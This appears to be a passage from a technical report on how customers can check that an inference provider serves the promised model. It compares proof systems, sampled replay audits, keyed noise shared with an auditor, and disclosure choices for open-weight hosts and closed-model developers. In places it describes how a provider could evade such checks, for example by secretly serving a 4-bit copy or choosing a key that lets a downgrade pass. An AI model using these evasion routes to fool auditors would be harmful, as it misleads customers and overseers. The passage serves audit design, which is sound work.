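Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts FlashProve's overhead at 70 to 95 times ordinary inference. *Sable*'s overhead is 41 to 50 times, at a cost of 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, or about $16 per million. At $2 an hour for an H100, FlashProve's speed implies a cost of about $5 per million. But the two systems prove different things. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the single token that follows a text of 1,024 tokens, while *Sable* checks every token in the answer and the random draws used to choose them.

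A provider can prove a random sample of its answers instead of all of them. If it secretly downgrades a tenth of its answers, a random sample of 30 has a 1 − 0.9^30 ≈ 96% chance of including at least one downgraded answer. Thirty *Sable* proofs would cost about $2. The provider must not learn which answers the customer will choose until it has sent the answers.

The accuracy of the proven model is a bigger obstacle than the price. FlashProve and *Sable* both prove a whole-number version of the model, so the provider has to serve that version. FlashProve's version chose a different greedy token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If an honest provider served the 16-bit model with greedy decoding and a customer asked for 30 one-token proofs, the provider would fail at least one with probability 1 − 0.932^30 ≈ 88%, even at the lower rate.

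Song's system avoids this by accepting ordinary rounding errors, but with its default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every answer and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth makes each proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

A proof does not show which GPU did the work. Song's version commits the provider to a number format without revealing it, so a customer can tell that the format has not changed but not whether it is BF16. If the provider committed to a 4-bit copy at the start, every later proof would still be valid, so someone has to inspect the committed model at least once.

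### Noise blinds the customer too

An attacker trying to identify the chip and a customer checking the precision both measure small numerical differences, which can be similar in size. In the replay tests on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a change of GPU looked much like a secret switch to an FP8 cache, so noise strong enough to hide the GPU would also hide the switch. Customers may reasonably suspect that a provider adding such noise is trying to hide a change in precision.

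Moderate noise may stop a customer but not an attacker, because the customer needs much stronger evidence to make an accusation than the attacker needs to choose which exploit to try first.

The provider can avoid much of this problem by disclosing information only to a chosen auditor. It can generate its noise from a secret key, as an engine generates random draws from a seed, and give the auditor the key. The auditor can then reproduce the noise exactly, so it doesn't interfere with replaying the answer, while everyone else sees noisy output. The provider can also tell the auditor the chip type, engine version and batch sizes in confidence, which makes the replay a far more sensitive test.

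Replaying answers to audit a provider only works if the provider can't prepare for the audit. The provider should publish a hash of the key in advance. Otherwise, it could search for a key that lets a 4-bit copy pass. Customers should choose the answers to replay from their own records, because the provider could choose answers from a specially prepared machine. The auditor also needs access to the weights, probably on the provider's premises if the model is closed.

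Customers then have to trust the auditor instead of the provider. That is an improvement if the auditor is independent and checks several providers, but less of one if the provider pays for the audit and can end it. The auditor also becomes a target for attackers, because it holds keys and configurations from many companies. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove most of the need for this trust, but someone would still have to inspect the committed model.

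### A host of open-weight models

Suppose a company serves Llama and Qwen models on 100 H100s, rented at $2 an hour each, or $4,800 a day in total. It has no secret weights to protect. Outsiders can build reference systems for its models, so they could probably identify its engine unless it added heavy noise. Its customers mainly worry that it might quantize the models.

This company should disclose almost everything. It can accept the contract terms suggested earlier, including customer-chosen seeds and configuration numbers, which take only a few bytes per request to store. It should return unrounded log probabilities. It can leave out the exact engine version, which customers don't need for most checks, but for security it should rely on installing updates promptly and keeping interfaces closed.

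Using batch-invariant kernels for every request would require up to 20 more GPUs, or $960 a day. That upper bound assumes that matrix multiplication takes up all of the running time. The company would do better to offer the kernels as an option for customers who need repeatable answers. Proofs make little sense here because an audit by replay at temperature zero costs about two cents, compared with $2 for 30 *Sable* proofs, and doesn't require the company to serve a less accurate model. Attestation is worth adding for customers who send confidential data, as long as they understand that it won't stop a determined operator with physical access.

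### A developer of a closed model

By contrast, a company that sells access to its own secret model would gain very little from adding noise to hide its hardware, because outsiders have no reference system for the model, and the noise would make the service worse. Withholding log probabilities is easier to justify, because they have helped researchers recover a model's last layer and estimate its width. But without them customers have no good way to check the precision, so the company should give them some other evidence of it.

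The best choice at present is an independent auditor working on the company's premises. The company would publish a hash of each model release, tell the auditor the promised number format, and record the seed, batch size and configuration used for every answer. Customers would send the auditor answers they doubted, along with a random selection of others. If the company uses several kinds of chip, the auditor needs a reference system for each kind. Attestation covers only some of them, and without a matching reference system, an ordinary difference between chips could look like a downgrade.

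*Sable* is unsuitable for this company because Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights. FlashProve hides the weights. Thirty texts of 1,024 tokens fit into two of its batches, which would take one H100 about seven minutes. The company could try FlashProve on one product where a whole-number model is accurate enough, and have the auditor confirm once that the committed weights are the ones the company advertises.
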